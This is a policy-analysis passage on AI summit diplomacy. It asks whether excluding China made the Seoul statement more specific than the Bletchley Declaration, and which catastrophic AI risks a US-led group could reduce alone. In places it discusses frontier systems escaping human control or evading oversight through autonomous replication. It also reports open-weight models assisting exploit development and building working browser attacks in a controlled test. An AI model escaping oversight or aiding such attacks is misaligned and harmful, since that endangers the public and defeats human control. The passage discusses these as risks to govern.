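Competition creates another difficulty for AI. In the example, A will accept level 8 whatever E does. Between rivals, what one state accepts may depend on what the other does, as Darren Jones expected with Washington and Beijing. If A will accept no more than E does, separate obligations do not help, and the group falls back to level 2. Gilligan's argument works best where a state's restraint does not give an advantage to members with looser limits.

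His historical cases give some support to the claim that the single obligation causes the trouble. The founders of the GATT, the 1947 trade agreement, let countries keep different tariffs and did not turn states away for being too protectionist. India was an early member. The Montreal Protocol likewise allowed members different levels of ozone-depleting chemicals. The European currency union, by contrast, has one money supply for all its members, and governments there argued about whether a "hard core" of states should go ahead first.

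Unlike the currency union, an AI summit statement can set different obligations for different members, even though they all endorse the same words. The Kyoto Protocol did this by giving its members separate emission targets. Phrases such as "as appropriate" already let each government choose its own level of commitment, but that level isn't written down, so nobody can tell afterwards whether the government has met it. Much of the vagueness that critics blame on broad membership may come from trying to fit unequal commitments into one sentence.

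### What the treaty record shows

*Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) tests whether demanding agreements attract fewer members. It begins with the Mediterranean Plan, an example from a 1996 article by Downs and colleagues. Countries reached consensus on the plan by dropping any meaningful restriction on dumping waste, and pollution then increased. This one case doesn't show whether such outcomes are typical.

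The data cover 211 environmental treaties and protocols that were open to every country. They include whether each text had certain features, such as numerical targets or a monitoring system, and how many countries had ratified it by 2006, which ranged from 1 to 180. The statistical model adjusts for each treaty's subject and how long it had been open, so the figures below compare treaties that are similar in those two respects.

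| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | 30 percent fewer |
| Monitoring | No significant difference |
| Enforcement | No significant difference |
| Procedure for settling disputes | 29 percent more |
| Assistance for all members | 79 percent more |
| Assistance for developing countries | 648 percent more |

Bernauer and colleagues conclude that governments need not weaken global treaties to attract members, but the results support a narrower claim. Numerical targets do deter countries from joining, and they are the feature in the table closest to what critics of the AI summits want more of. However, a treaty can offset this effect. The Montreal Protocol had targets, monitoring, enforcement and money for developing countries, and 164 countries had ratified it.

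The finding on monitoring suggests that checks do not drive countries away, which would encourage anyone who wanted to add a progress review to a summit text. But Bernauer and colleagues admit that many of the monitoring provisions may be too weak to deter countries from joining. They recorded only whether a treaty had such a provision, since they could not reliably grade how strict it was.

A larger problem is that the test begins after negotiations have ended. If diplomats had already removed whatever reluctant states disliked, the finished treaties would attract many members and the data would not show the trade-off. For this reason, the researchers say that their estimates probably understate how much specific obligations deter countries, and that a dilemma may well exist at the bargaining stage. Their evidence therefore bears more on Barrett's mechanism than on Underdal's, while the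 dispute over China is mostly about Underdal's. The evidence also comes from binding treaties. Endorsing a voluntary statement commits a government to less, so specific wording might deter fewer governments.

The trade-off may also depend on timing. In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that it appears in a large group's first trade agreement, when the members want very different things. They expect it to be absent from follow-up agreements. If the same holds for AI, the earliest summit texts should show the trade-off most clearly.

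### How the dilemma entered AI governance

Three years before Bletchley, Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp applied this literature to AI in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). They asked whether the world should have one central organisation for AI or several separate ones, and looked for lessons in the history of other international regimes. One difficulty they found with a central body was the "breadth vs. depth dilemma".

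They argued that the main attraction of a central body would be its power to keep policy coordinated and coherent without splitting states into rival memberships. To be powerful it would need strict commitments, which would keep some states out, so it was unlikely to be both strong and universal. They expected that in AI it would be especially hard to get the important states to join, because the leading developers included powerful states that had already resisted international rules on landmines and cyberwarfare.

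Cihon and colleagues also saw risks in sacrificing depth for breadth, and they discussed a smaller, looser arrangement that may have helped. The US-led Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate worked outside the deadlocked UN climate talks. Some observers considered it useful because it obtained voluntary commitments from countries that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind. Cihon and colleagues noted that some people had already recommended starting with a critical mass of states for military AI.

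Their dilemma applies most clearly to the institution they had in mind, a permanent body with strong powers. The AI summits are a much weaker arrangement, with no binding commitments to deter states from joining. If strictness were the only obstacle to agreement, a voluntary summit could be quite specific. Summits often aren't, which suggests that governments also dislike precise wording even when it doesn't bind them.

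### What the models leave out

Underdal's law assumes that governments consider a proposal only on its own merits, but they can link it to other issues. A state that would accept only level 2 on AI safety might accept level 5 in exchange for a concession on trade or technology. Linkage can also be a threat. Barrett explains in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that if a treaty's members restrict trade with outsiders, each country prefers to join once enough others have. The Montreal Protocol banned trade in ozone-depleting substances with countries that stayed out.

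Threats of this kind are only a partial answer. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, find that tying trade to a shared problem produces, at best, a coordination game. Each country does well to copy the others, so the group can settle on a good outcome or get stuck in a bad one. In AI, the obvious thing to trade is advanced chips, which Beijing wants and Washington restricts. Governments would have to value the safety commitment more than the strategic advantage they gave up, and Washington restricts chips because it values that advantage highly.

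States can also pay each other. In the example, persuading E to move from 2 to 5 would raise safety to 5 on both measures, so the other four should be willing to spend a good deal on it. Bernauer and colleagues found that assistance had a large effect on ratification, which suggests that payment brings in members. Barrett argues that payments alone have almost no effect on how much cooperation a self-enforcing treaty can sustain, because somebody then has to make sure that the rich countries keep paying. The two findings are compatible, because Barrett is writing about what members do once they have joined. Most of the assistance in environmental treaties also went to countries that lacked money or technical capacity, which may not describe China's position in AI.

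Governments can pressure a reluctant state into an agreement without compensating it. Hovi and Sprinz describe how the European Community adopted limits on pollution from large power plants in the 1980s, when every member still had a veto and Britain was the least willing. The other governments compensated Britain's allies until Britain was the only opponent left, and it then gave way. The law of the least ambitious program does not account for the possibility that a government may be willing to block a text alongside others but reluctant to do so alone.

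The models also treat each state's preferences as fixed before the talks begin. Some supporters of China's invitation to Bletchley hoped to change those preferences. In the example, including E would produce the higher sum as well as the higher minimum if E moved only from 2 to just above 3.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom also expected reluctant states to become more willing, but before they joined. That is plausible when membership brings something valuable, such as access to a large market, because outsiders have a reason to meet the entry conditions. An AI summit offers a seat at a meeting and a place on a list of names. A government that can easily do without those has little reason to change its policy to get them, so a small group that waits for China to become more willing may need to offer it more.

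## Which catastrophic risks can be reduced without China's agreement?

A summit without China would be pointless only if every danger were a weakest-link problem, in which the least careful developer determines everyone's risk. Some dangers depend more on whoever has the most capable models, or on the total of everyone's precautions, and a US-led agreement could do a good deal to reduce those without China. How long its benefits would last depends on how far behind Chinese developers are.

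### How far behind is China?

Open-weight models are the easiest Chinese models to compare because anyone can download and test them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model, whose weights are private, first matched each open-weight model's score. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days (about three months) behind by 3 December. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

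The lag is longer in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The top open-weight model at the time was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, it scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index, between American models released in March (157) and April (162). The best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two slightly older Chinese models and put their lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

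These figures only approximate the gap between the two countries. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. That could be true in China too, where developers seem to be starting to keep their best models proprietary, according to *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The estimated lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts it at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests whose contents are private. Overall, the estimates range from about two to ten months.

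### Misuse of open-weight models

This danger comes closest to the weakest-link problem, since an attacker can use whichever capable model refuses least. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, and found that it would help develop software exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the same model refused none of the offensive-cyber and dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it.

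An American lead can give defenders time to prepare for these models, although American safeguards do not protect anyone from them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities by itself. Anthropic says this helped Firefox fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A US-led agreement could require developers to give defenders similar early access whenever they build a model with dangerous new hacking skills.

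Even then, attackers can learn from the patches. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 analyzed Firefox patches that had not yet reached users. It identified the flaws being fixed and built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each.

A few months' delay helps less against biological weapons than against cyberattacks. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, writes in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. A software company can fix a flaw in days, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer.

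To reduce this danger, China would have to promise to stop its developers from releasing the weights of any model above a severe-risk threshold, a level of capability that governments would treat as unacceptable without safeguards. Training models to refuse dangerous requests would do little, since users can remove such safeguards once they have the weights. China's 2023 initiative asked for something close to the opposite of such a ban, the open-source release of AI technologies.

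Washington would have to restrict releases too. By Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the frontier in early December. Open-weight models would therefore have been at most six months behind without Chinese releases, instead of three, and still three months behind if only the American releases were removed.

A like-minded group can at least prepare for attacks without China's consent. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking democracies, urged organisations to prepare for AI-assisted hacking. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) infers that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep these capabilities from malicious actors. Amodei wants democracies' law enforcement and intelligence agencies to cooperate against terrorists who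 try to build biological weapons with AI, which also doesn't require China's consent.

### Losing control of a frontier system

The first AI system able to escape human control will probably come from a leading developer, and the leading developers are American, so safety depends mainly on them at first. Amodei proposes that the United States require independent tests of powerful models for loss of control and other dangers, and that the government be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks. If the tests worked, they would reduce the danger from the first such systems whatever China did.

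Some months later, a Chinese developer might have a system with the same abilities. Suppose, for illustration, that American and Chinese systems each carry an independent 10 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 19 percent (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). If a US-led agreement cuts the American figure to 1 percent, the total falls to about 11 percent. If China makes the same cut, the total falls to about 2 percent. On these numbers, an agreement without China removes almost half the risk, but most of the remaining risk comes from Chinese systems, which the agreement doesn't cover.

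The outlook is worse if nobody knows how to make such a system safe, because then the only precaution is not to build it. An American pause would protect people only until Chinese developers caught up.

If American developers paused, Chinese developers might need longer to catch up than the present gap suggests. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy their abilities, a practice known as distillation. During a pause, there would be no newer American models to copy. Chinese developers also have less computing power. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. The Chinese figure excludes foreign data centres, where Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models, according to press reports that Anthropic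 cites. An American pause could therefore last longer than a few months, but without China's agreement it would only delay the risks.

### Cutting corners in a race

A developer that fears being overtaken may shorten its safety tests, which makes both other dangers worse. In this case, the leading developer's caution depends on how close its competitors are.

The closest competitors are American companies. In October 2026, according to Mantell and Stewart, the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were within three points of one another on Epoch's general index. The best open-weight models have trailed the frontier by an average of eight points this year. A US law that applied to all three companies would stop any of them from gaining an advantage by skipping tests, and the US could pass it without China's agreement.

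However, fear of Chinese competition may stop Washington from passing such a law, as Darren Jones warned before the Bletchley summit. Anthropic, which opposes giving China more chips, concedes that a close race would push companies to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate.

How cautious the United States can be without falling behind China depends on the length of its lead. A six-month testing delay would turn a three-month lead into a three-month deficit, but an 18-month lead would still leave the United States a year ahead. A short lead therefore strengthens the case for including China, because either country would lose ground if it were careful for long and the other were not. With a long lead, the United States and its allies could do more by themselves. Chinese open-weight models would also reach any given level of danger later, although Chinese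 developers might skip more tests to catch up.

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, could agree between themselves to slow the AI race without a summit. They held their own talks on AI in 2026.

### Should democracies gain a lead first?

Some people who worry about a race want to escape it by getting further ahead. Amodei made the best-known version of this argument in an October 2024 essay, which *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024) quotes at length. He proposed that a coalition of democracies gain "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" by developing AI quickly and denying chips to its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and would share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. In the end, its adversaries would be "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world".

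Amodei's 2026 essay keeps this plan and adds coordinated rules on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. Members of the coalition would share chips with each other and withhold them from outsiders. Less natural allies could join once they met its standards, and ideally the whole world would eventually join. Anthropic's paper, published a month earlier, says the United States and its allies might be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts but expects them to go best when the United States is far ahead.

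Access to chips would give Beijing a stronger reason to change its policies than a seat at a summit does. Apart from bargaining, Amodei wants a lead because he fears that AI could make autocratic repression permanent.

There is less evidence so far that democracies can gain such a lead. The United States has restricted chip exports to China for several years, yet the cyber gap is narrowing, according to AISI's figures. In Raschka's comparison, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it was released around January 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it was released. Anthropic blames smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation, and expects the lead to grow if Washington stops them. It may be right, since executives at Chinese labs complain about the shortage of chips. But Anthropic gives no example of a rival that became more cooperative as it fell further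 behind. It also competes with the Chinese developers, so it would gain commercially from tighter controls.

Max Tegmark, an MIT researcher, replied to the 2024 essay that this strategy would start a "suicide race" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. He expects a Western dash for AGI to provoke a Chinese one, with both sides neglecting safety. He thinks both would lose if either built AGI before anyone knew how to control it, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser.

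Tegmark would have each country adopt binding safety standards out of self-interest, as countries already do for drugs and aircraft. Each would bar AGI until its developers showed they could control it. The United States and China could then align their standards and press other countries to follow. His plan therefore also begins without an agreement with China. It even overlaps with Amodei's later position, since both men want American regulators to be able to block unsafe models.

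They differ mainly over how hard AGI will be to control. A lead would give developers enough time to solve that problem if it takes a year or two, but if it takes decades, a lead only determines who loses control first. Tegmark considers a solution before AGI highly unlikely at the present pace and says that waiting another couple of decades would be worth it. China might race whatever the West does, which weakens his claim that Western racing "virtually guarantees" Chinese racing. Anthropic notes that Beijing began its main chip programmes years before the American export controls.

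In a later post, Tegmark described a camp within AI safety whose members call superintelligence inevitable and conclude that their own side had better build it. Current Affairs magazine, reviewing a later Amodei essay on AI risks, accused him of a "shockingly simplistic view of international relations" that divides the world into good democracies and bad autocracies.

### Which safety problems can rivals work on together?

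Rivals can sometimes share safety technology without giving up an advantage. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites this case and looks for AI research that would be similarly safe to share. It considers whether joint work could advance AI capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, reveal sensitive information or give a rival the chance to do harm.

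Bucknall and colleagues judge verification research and shared protocols to be the most suitable areas for cooperation between rivals. Verification means confirming a claim, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model, so working on it together need not help anyone build a better model. But inspectors might learn about a data centre's security, and a rival could hide a backdoor in jointly developed tools. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people to find flaws. Protocols include common definitions of an AI incident and methods for setting risk thresholds. They mostly consist of what both sides already know, though governments may try to shape them to their own advantage.

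Cooperating on shared infrastructure and model evaluations is harder. Researchers can use a computing cluster built for safety work to train dangerous models. Evaluators try to draw out a model's best performance, and a rival could use the same techniques to improve its own systems. Testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons may also reveal national secrets. The United States and China would probably find it easier to agree on how to report an accident than to jointly test models for help with bioweapons, although the tests would reveal more about catastrophic misuse. These are expert judgments about risk, and Bucknall and colleagues did not try to compare the benefits of each kind of work.

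Experts in the two countries share some of these priorities. At one unofficial dialogue, Western and Chinese academics identified verification as a possible area of cooperation. Since 2017, when it overtook Britain, China has been the most common source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, although most of the Americans' papers have none. Both countries took part in an international scientific report on advanced AI in 2024.

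Anthropic acknowledges that more researchers in Chinese labs and policy circles now worry about safety. But it reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and that none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. So although agreement among scientists makes joint research easier, it is weak evidence that Beijing would accept limits on its companies.

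### What if the United States stayed out?

An agreement that included China but not the United States would do little about the first systems capable of escaping control, because American companies would probably build them. Stronger wording in the Paris statement would not have removed this limitation, since the United States declined to endorse it. Other governments could ban unsafe American models from their markets, but a system can escape during development, before anyone sells it.

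Such an agreement would not slow the race much either. If only the countries that are behind slowed down, the American lead would grow. That might relieve some of the pressure on Washington, but Beijing would have little reason to accept it.

China's agreement matters more than America's for open-weight models because Chinese companies release the most capable ones. A Chinese commitment to withhold the most dangerous weights would delay their spread even if American companies made no such commitment. Based on Raschka's December figures, the delay would be about three months, the gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo. A longer delay would require commitments from both countries.

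## Did the wording become more specific when China stayed out? Bletchley and Seoul compared

Critics of China's invitation to Bletchley predicted that any text Beijing could accept would be vague. The first two summits allow a rough test of this, because China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023 but not the Seoul Ministerial Statement of May 2024. The Seoul statement was more specific about catastrophic risk, but it is harder to show that China's absence was the reason, and the statement's most specific promise produced very little.

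### What China endorsed at Bletchley

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* names catastrophic harm, which is the first of the five marks of specificity. The governments wrote that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They attributed the danger to misuse and "unintended issues of control", were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and admitted that nobody fully understands what these models can do.

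The Bletchley Declaration does badly on the other four criteria. It names biotechnology but does not describe anything dangerous that a model might do in that field, such as helping someone make a virus more infectious. It sets no threshold at which a model would need extra safeguards. The only date it gives is for a meeting in 2024, with no work due by then, and it includes no arrangements for reviewing progress.

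The governments came closest to setting themselves a task when they promised to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research" on frontier AI safety, but almost any research grant would satisfy that promise. They also put "building respective risk-based policies" on their agenda without specifying what those policies should require. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* describes the Declaration as calling on developers to submit frontier models for safety testing, which overstates the request. The governments gave developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing, and encouraged them to be open about their plans.

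The hedge "as appropriate" appears three times, "where appropriate" twice and "national circumstances" twice. The most important one is in the main promise on frontier AI, where the governments resolve to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". The hedge applies only to "act", so the governments promised without reservation to study the risks but left open whether they would do anything about them.

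Several governments wanted flexibility, and the published papers do not show who asked for the references to national circumstances or the Declaration's other qualifications. China's own initiative, two weeks before the summit, had demanded respect for differences between national policies. But Britain's record of the discussions, *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), also refers to "national circumstances" and reports that "many participants" thought countries might need their own approaches. The Declaration also recommends "pro-innovation" regulation, which suited Britain and the United States at least as well as China.

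### The testing statement of the following day

On 2 November, the day after China endorsed the Declaration, a smaller group reached a more practical agreement. The group consisted of Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU, along with AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Britain published the outcome as *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the summit's chair.

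The governments planned to invest in their own ability to test models and to share the results with other countries where a model would be deployed. They would also explore staff exchanges and work towards shared testing methods. Britain's new AI Safety Institute was to have a testing process ready for the next generation of models, including those due out in 2024. The statement therefore contains tasks for governments and, in Britain's case, a date, whereas the Declaration has hardly any tasks and no such date.

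In other ways the statement is no more specific. The participants referred to risks to national security and the "safety of the population", but not to catastrophe, weapons or loss of control. "As appropriate" appears three times, as often as in the Declaration, and the governments would invest only "depending on their circumstances". Sandle, Coulter and colleagues reported for Reuters that Sunak told reporters governments and companies would work together on testing new models before release. In the statement, no company promised to hold back a model that failed a test.

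It is unclear whether anyone asked China to join, although its delegate, Wu Zhaohui, was at the summit that day. When a reporter asked why Britain had not invited China to discuss testing, Sunak said that Britain engaged with China where possible but also protected itself against risks. China's technology ministry declined to tell Reuters why China had not agreed to the plan.

The ten governments would probably not have made this plan with China, even if Beijing had accepted every word of it. They intended to work with others that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities", and joint testing is hard for rivals because it can reveal national secrets.

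This is the best evidence from Bletchley for the critics, because it suggests that governments will make some promises only to partners they trust. But it is not evidence that governments should have kept China out of the summit, since China's endorsement of the Declaration on Wednesday did not stop the ten from going further on Thursday. The ten also left out 17 other countries that had endorsed the Declaration, including India, Brazil and Switzerland.

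### What the ministers added in Seoul

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. It also produced one text from a small group and one from a large group, but this time the large group's text was more specific.

The small group was the same ten countries and the EU, whose leaders met by video on the first day and adopted the Seoul Declaration. According to CSIS, the hosts invited China only to the ministers' meeting on the second day, so it had no chance to endorse the leaders' text. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI* found that the leaders mostly repeated what governments had already agreed at Bletchley.

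In the version published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the leaders refer to a "broad range of risks" without describing any catastrophe. An annex on safety science lists steps that governments "may" take together, such as sharing information about models and creating joint tests. They also intend to "report progress", but don't specify to whom or by when.

China's absence shows more in what the Seoul leaders said about politics than in what they said about risk. They promised to "protect and promote democratic values", a phrase that does not appear in the Bletchley Declaration. But they did not mention domestic surveillance, which Anu Bradford thought China's presence had kept off the agenda at Bletchley.

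On the second day, 27 countries and the EU adopted the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The difference from Bletchley is clearest in the passages on danger.

| Subject | Bletchley Declaration, with China | Seoul Ministerial Statement, without China |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | "potential intentional misuse", especially in "cybersecurity and biotechnology" | models that "meaningfully assist non-state actors" with "chemical or biological weapons" |
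| Loss of control | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | models that "evade human oversight", including by "autonomous replication and adaptation" |
| Scale of harm | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "severe risks" |
| Response | "identify, understand and as appropriate act" | "identify thresholds", with proposals before the Paris summit |

A testing laboratory could use the Seoul wording to choose its tests. For example, it could check whether a model helps a novice make a nerve agent, or whether the model can copy itself to another computer without permission. The Bletchley wording is too general to identify which tests to run.

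However, the text that China endorsed uses stronger language about the scale of harm. The ministers' statement refers to "severe" risks and never uses the word "catastrophic". Its examples include biological weapons and AI systems that spread without permission, so it seems fair to count the first mark as met. But a reader who judged the two texts by how alarming they sound would conclude that China's departure had weakened the language.

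The most important addition is the plan for thresholds. The ministers intended to work out, with companies and researchers, the point at which a model's risks would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations" and nobody should develop or release it without them. They would also define the capabilities that could create such risks. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France.

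"Plan" and "ambition" are weak words, and a government could miss the deadline without breaking a promise. Even so, the passage specifies a task, who will do it and a date. The ministers also planned for their AI safety institutes to share test data and help write testing guidelines. The statement uses "as appropriate" only once, in that sentence, even though it is longer than the Bletchley Declaration. It does not use "national circumstances", though the ministers acknowledged their "different domestic capacities".

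The next table sets all four texts against the five marks. The last row adds up "as appropriate" and "where appropriate".

| | Bletchley Declaration | Bletchley testing statement | Seoul Declaration and annex | Seoul Ministerial Statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China included | Yes | No | No | No |
| Catastrophic harm | Yes | No | No | Yes, as "severe risks" |
| Dangerous capabilities | No | No | No | Yes |
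| Task for a named actor | Barely | Yes | Possible steps only | Yes |
| Date for the work | No | For Britain only | No | Yes |
| Check on progress | No | No | No | No |
| Hedges | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

### Did China sign the Seoul text?

At least one account, the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit*, reports that the organisers invited Chinese representatives and companies to the ministerial session and a parallel forum, "where they signed ministerial and business statements".

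China did not join the ministers' statement at Seoul. The official text lists the ministers by country in its first sentence, and China is not among them. The British government gave the same list in its press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, and noted separately that China had attended in person and joined that day's safety discussions. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024), published the same day, describes China as present but "not part of the agreements". The Foundation may have confused the Chinese government with the Chinese developer Zhipu, which did sign a set of company commitments at the summit.

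*Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists 19 governments as the main participants in the ministers' sessions. All except China adopted the statement. Brazil and Ireland, the other two countries that had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but not the Seoul text, are not on the list. They may not have sent anyone senior, and the EU's endorsement of the statement covers Ireland to some extent.

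The number of countries hardly changed, because Mexico and New Zealand joined. India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are on both lists. None of the four belongs to a Western alliance, and all of them accepted the passages on weapons, human oversight and thresholds. A large and politically mixed group can evidently agree on specific language about catastrophic risk, at least without China.

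### Was China's absence the reason?

Nobody has reported why China did not endorse the statement. The British government gave no reason, and neither did *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI* (Landi, 2024), an article in The Independent that noted China's absence. Any explanation therefore has to rely on indirect evidence.

According to the critics, Beijing objected to the specific passages and the hosts kept them anyway. This explanation fits the order of events, and Beijing could have had reasons to object. The ministers accepted a growing role in promoting "credible external evaluations" of models developed in their countries, which could mean outsiders examining Chinese systems. Beijing might also have feared that Western governments would use thresholds to justify restrictions on Chinese technology.

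But China had already endorsed much of the substance in its own 2023 initiative. A few months after Seoul, a Chinese standards body published a safety framework that covered frontier risks at length, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. The Carnegie Endowment found that a set of safety commitments by Chinese companies closely resembled the set companies had signed in Seoul. None of this suggests that Beijing found the subject itself unacceptable, though governments sometimes reject in a joint text what they accept at home, because a joint text lets others ask questions.

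China may have objected to the process. Beijing had complained in 2023 about "exclusive groups", and in Seoul the hosts asked China to join a second-day text after ten other countries had adopted their own without it. Alternatively, Chinese officials may not have had time to get approval from Beijing. Both explanations are guesses, as is the critics'.

Other changes between the two summits could have made the wording more specific regardless of what China did. According to the UK government's summary of Bletchley, some participants had already suggested a form of threshold: once a model reached certain capabilities, it should have to pass through "gates" by being proven safe before deployment. The participants left that and other "more ambitious policies" for the summits in South Korea and France. If governments planned in November to discuss thresholds in May, then the discussion in Seoul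 is weak evidence that China's absence made the wording more specific.

The ministers at Seoul also had a scientific report to draw on. At Bletchley every country present, including China, had welcomed a British plan for a scientific report on frontier AI, and the interim version of what became the International AI Safety Report came out as the Seoul summit opened. Concordia AI, whose chief executive spoke at the ministers' session, notes that the participants discussed the report's findings. Governments can write more exactly about how AI might help to make a weapon once they have read an agreed description of it than while they are still arguing about whether the risk exists.

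The day before the ministers met, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each promising to publish, before the Paris summit, its plan for handling severe risks. Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, paired the companies' promise to set thresholds beyond which they would not release a model with the governments' promise to set thresholds "where risks become severe". Much of the precision in the ministers' wording may have come from the companies.

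The other Seoul text is the best evidence against the critics' explanation. China was absent from both texts, yet the leaders of ten friendly governments wrote a vaguer one than 27 ministers did a day later, so leaving China out was not enough to make a text specific. The difference most likely comes from the format. Leaders' declarations usually cover the whole subject in a few paragraphs, while these ministers had set out to agree on "actionable items".

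That comparison cannot show whether China's absence was necessary for the more specific wording. Showing that would require a draft China had seen and the changes it asked for, or a text from the same month that China had endorsed, and neither is public. The ministers may have been able to write about autonomous replication only because nobody in the drafting had to satisfy Beijing. Or China might have endorsed every word if the hosts had tried harder to get its agreement.

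Sunak had defended inviting China against members of his own party, so he badly needed its name on the Bletchley text. By Seoul he had already shown that China would take part, so the hosts had less reason to soften the wording to keep China involved.

China's absence also had a drawback, because a threshold that bound only the 27 would not have applied to Chinese open-weight models. Those models matter most for help with biological weapons, one of the dangers that the ministers described most precisely.

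### What became of the thresholds?

The ministers' deadline was the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. The first visible work took place at the OECD, to which China does not belong. The OECD ran a public consultation that closed on 10 September 2024 and asked, among other things, whether thresholds should depend on the computing power used to train a model. It also surveyed experts. In November the researchers presented preliminary results to an OECD expert group and noted the importance that the Seoul summit had given to thresholds (OECD, 2025).

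Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, published the full results. They had invited 379 experts, and 166 took part, giving their views on 98 statements. The survey distinguished several things that a government might mean by a threshold:

- A compute threshold applies to any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power.
- A capability threshold combines something a model can do with the safeguards that would make it acceptable.
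- A red line is a capability that no safeguard would make acceptable.
- A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm.

Aviation has a risk threshold of this kind. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* cites the American rule that failures which would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Regulators can set such a figure because they have decades of flights and accidents to count. AI has few past incidents, and the systems keep changing.

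The experts agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them, and that companies should tell the public when their models cross one. Most rejected computing power as the sole test of unacceptable risk, because it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. They disagreed about how to justify a particular threshold and how many levels there should be, and some doubted that thresholds were a suitable tool at all. Nobody could have turned these answers directly into a number or a list of forbidden capabilities.

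Before the Paris summit, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, urged the governments that had endorsed the Seoul statement to take "first steps" together there. It first suggested that they agree on the need for international thresholds, a modest request given that the ministers had hoped to have proposals ready by then.

On 7 February, three days before the summit, the OECD and the British institute held a two-hour session on the subject at a university outside Paris. The programme, *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), cites the ministers' ambition as background. One of the two panels was titled "Why (or why not) thresholds?" No minister was on the programme, and the panellists came from companies, research groups and the nuclear industry's international agency, with one official each from the EU's AI Office and the British institute.

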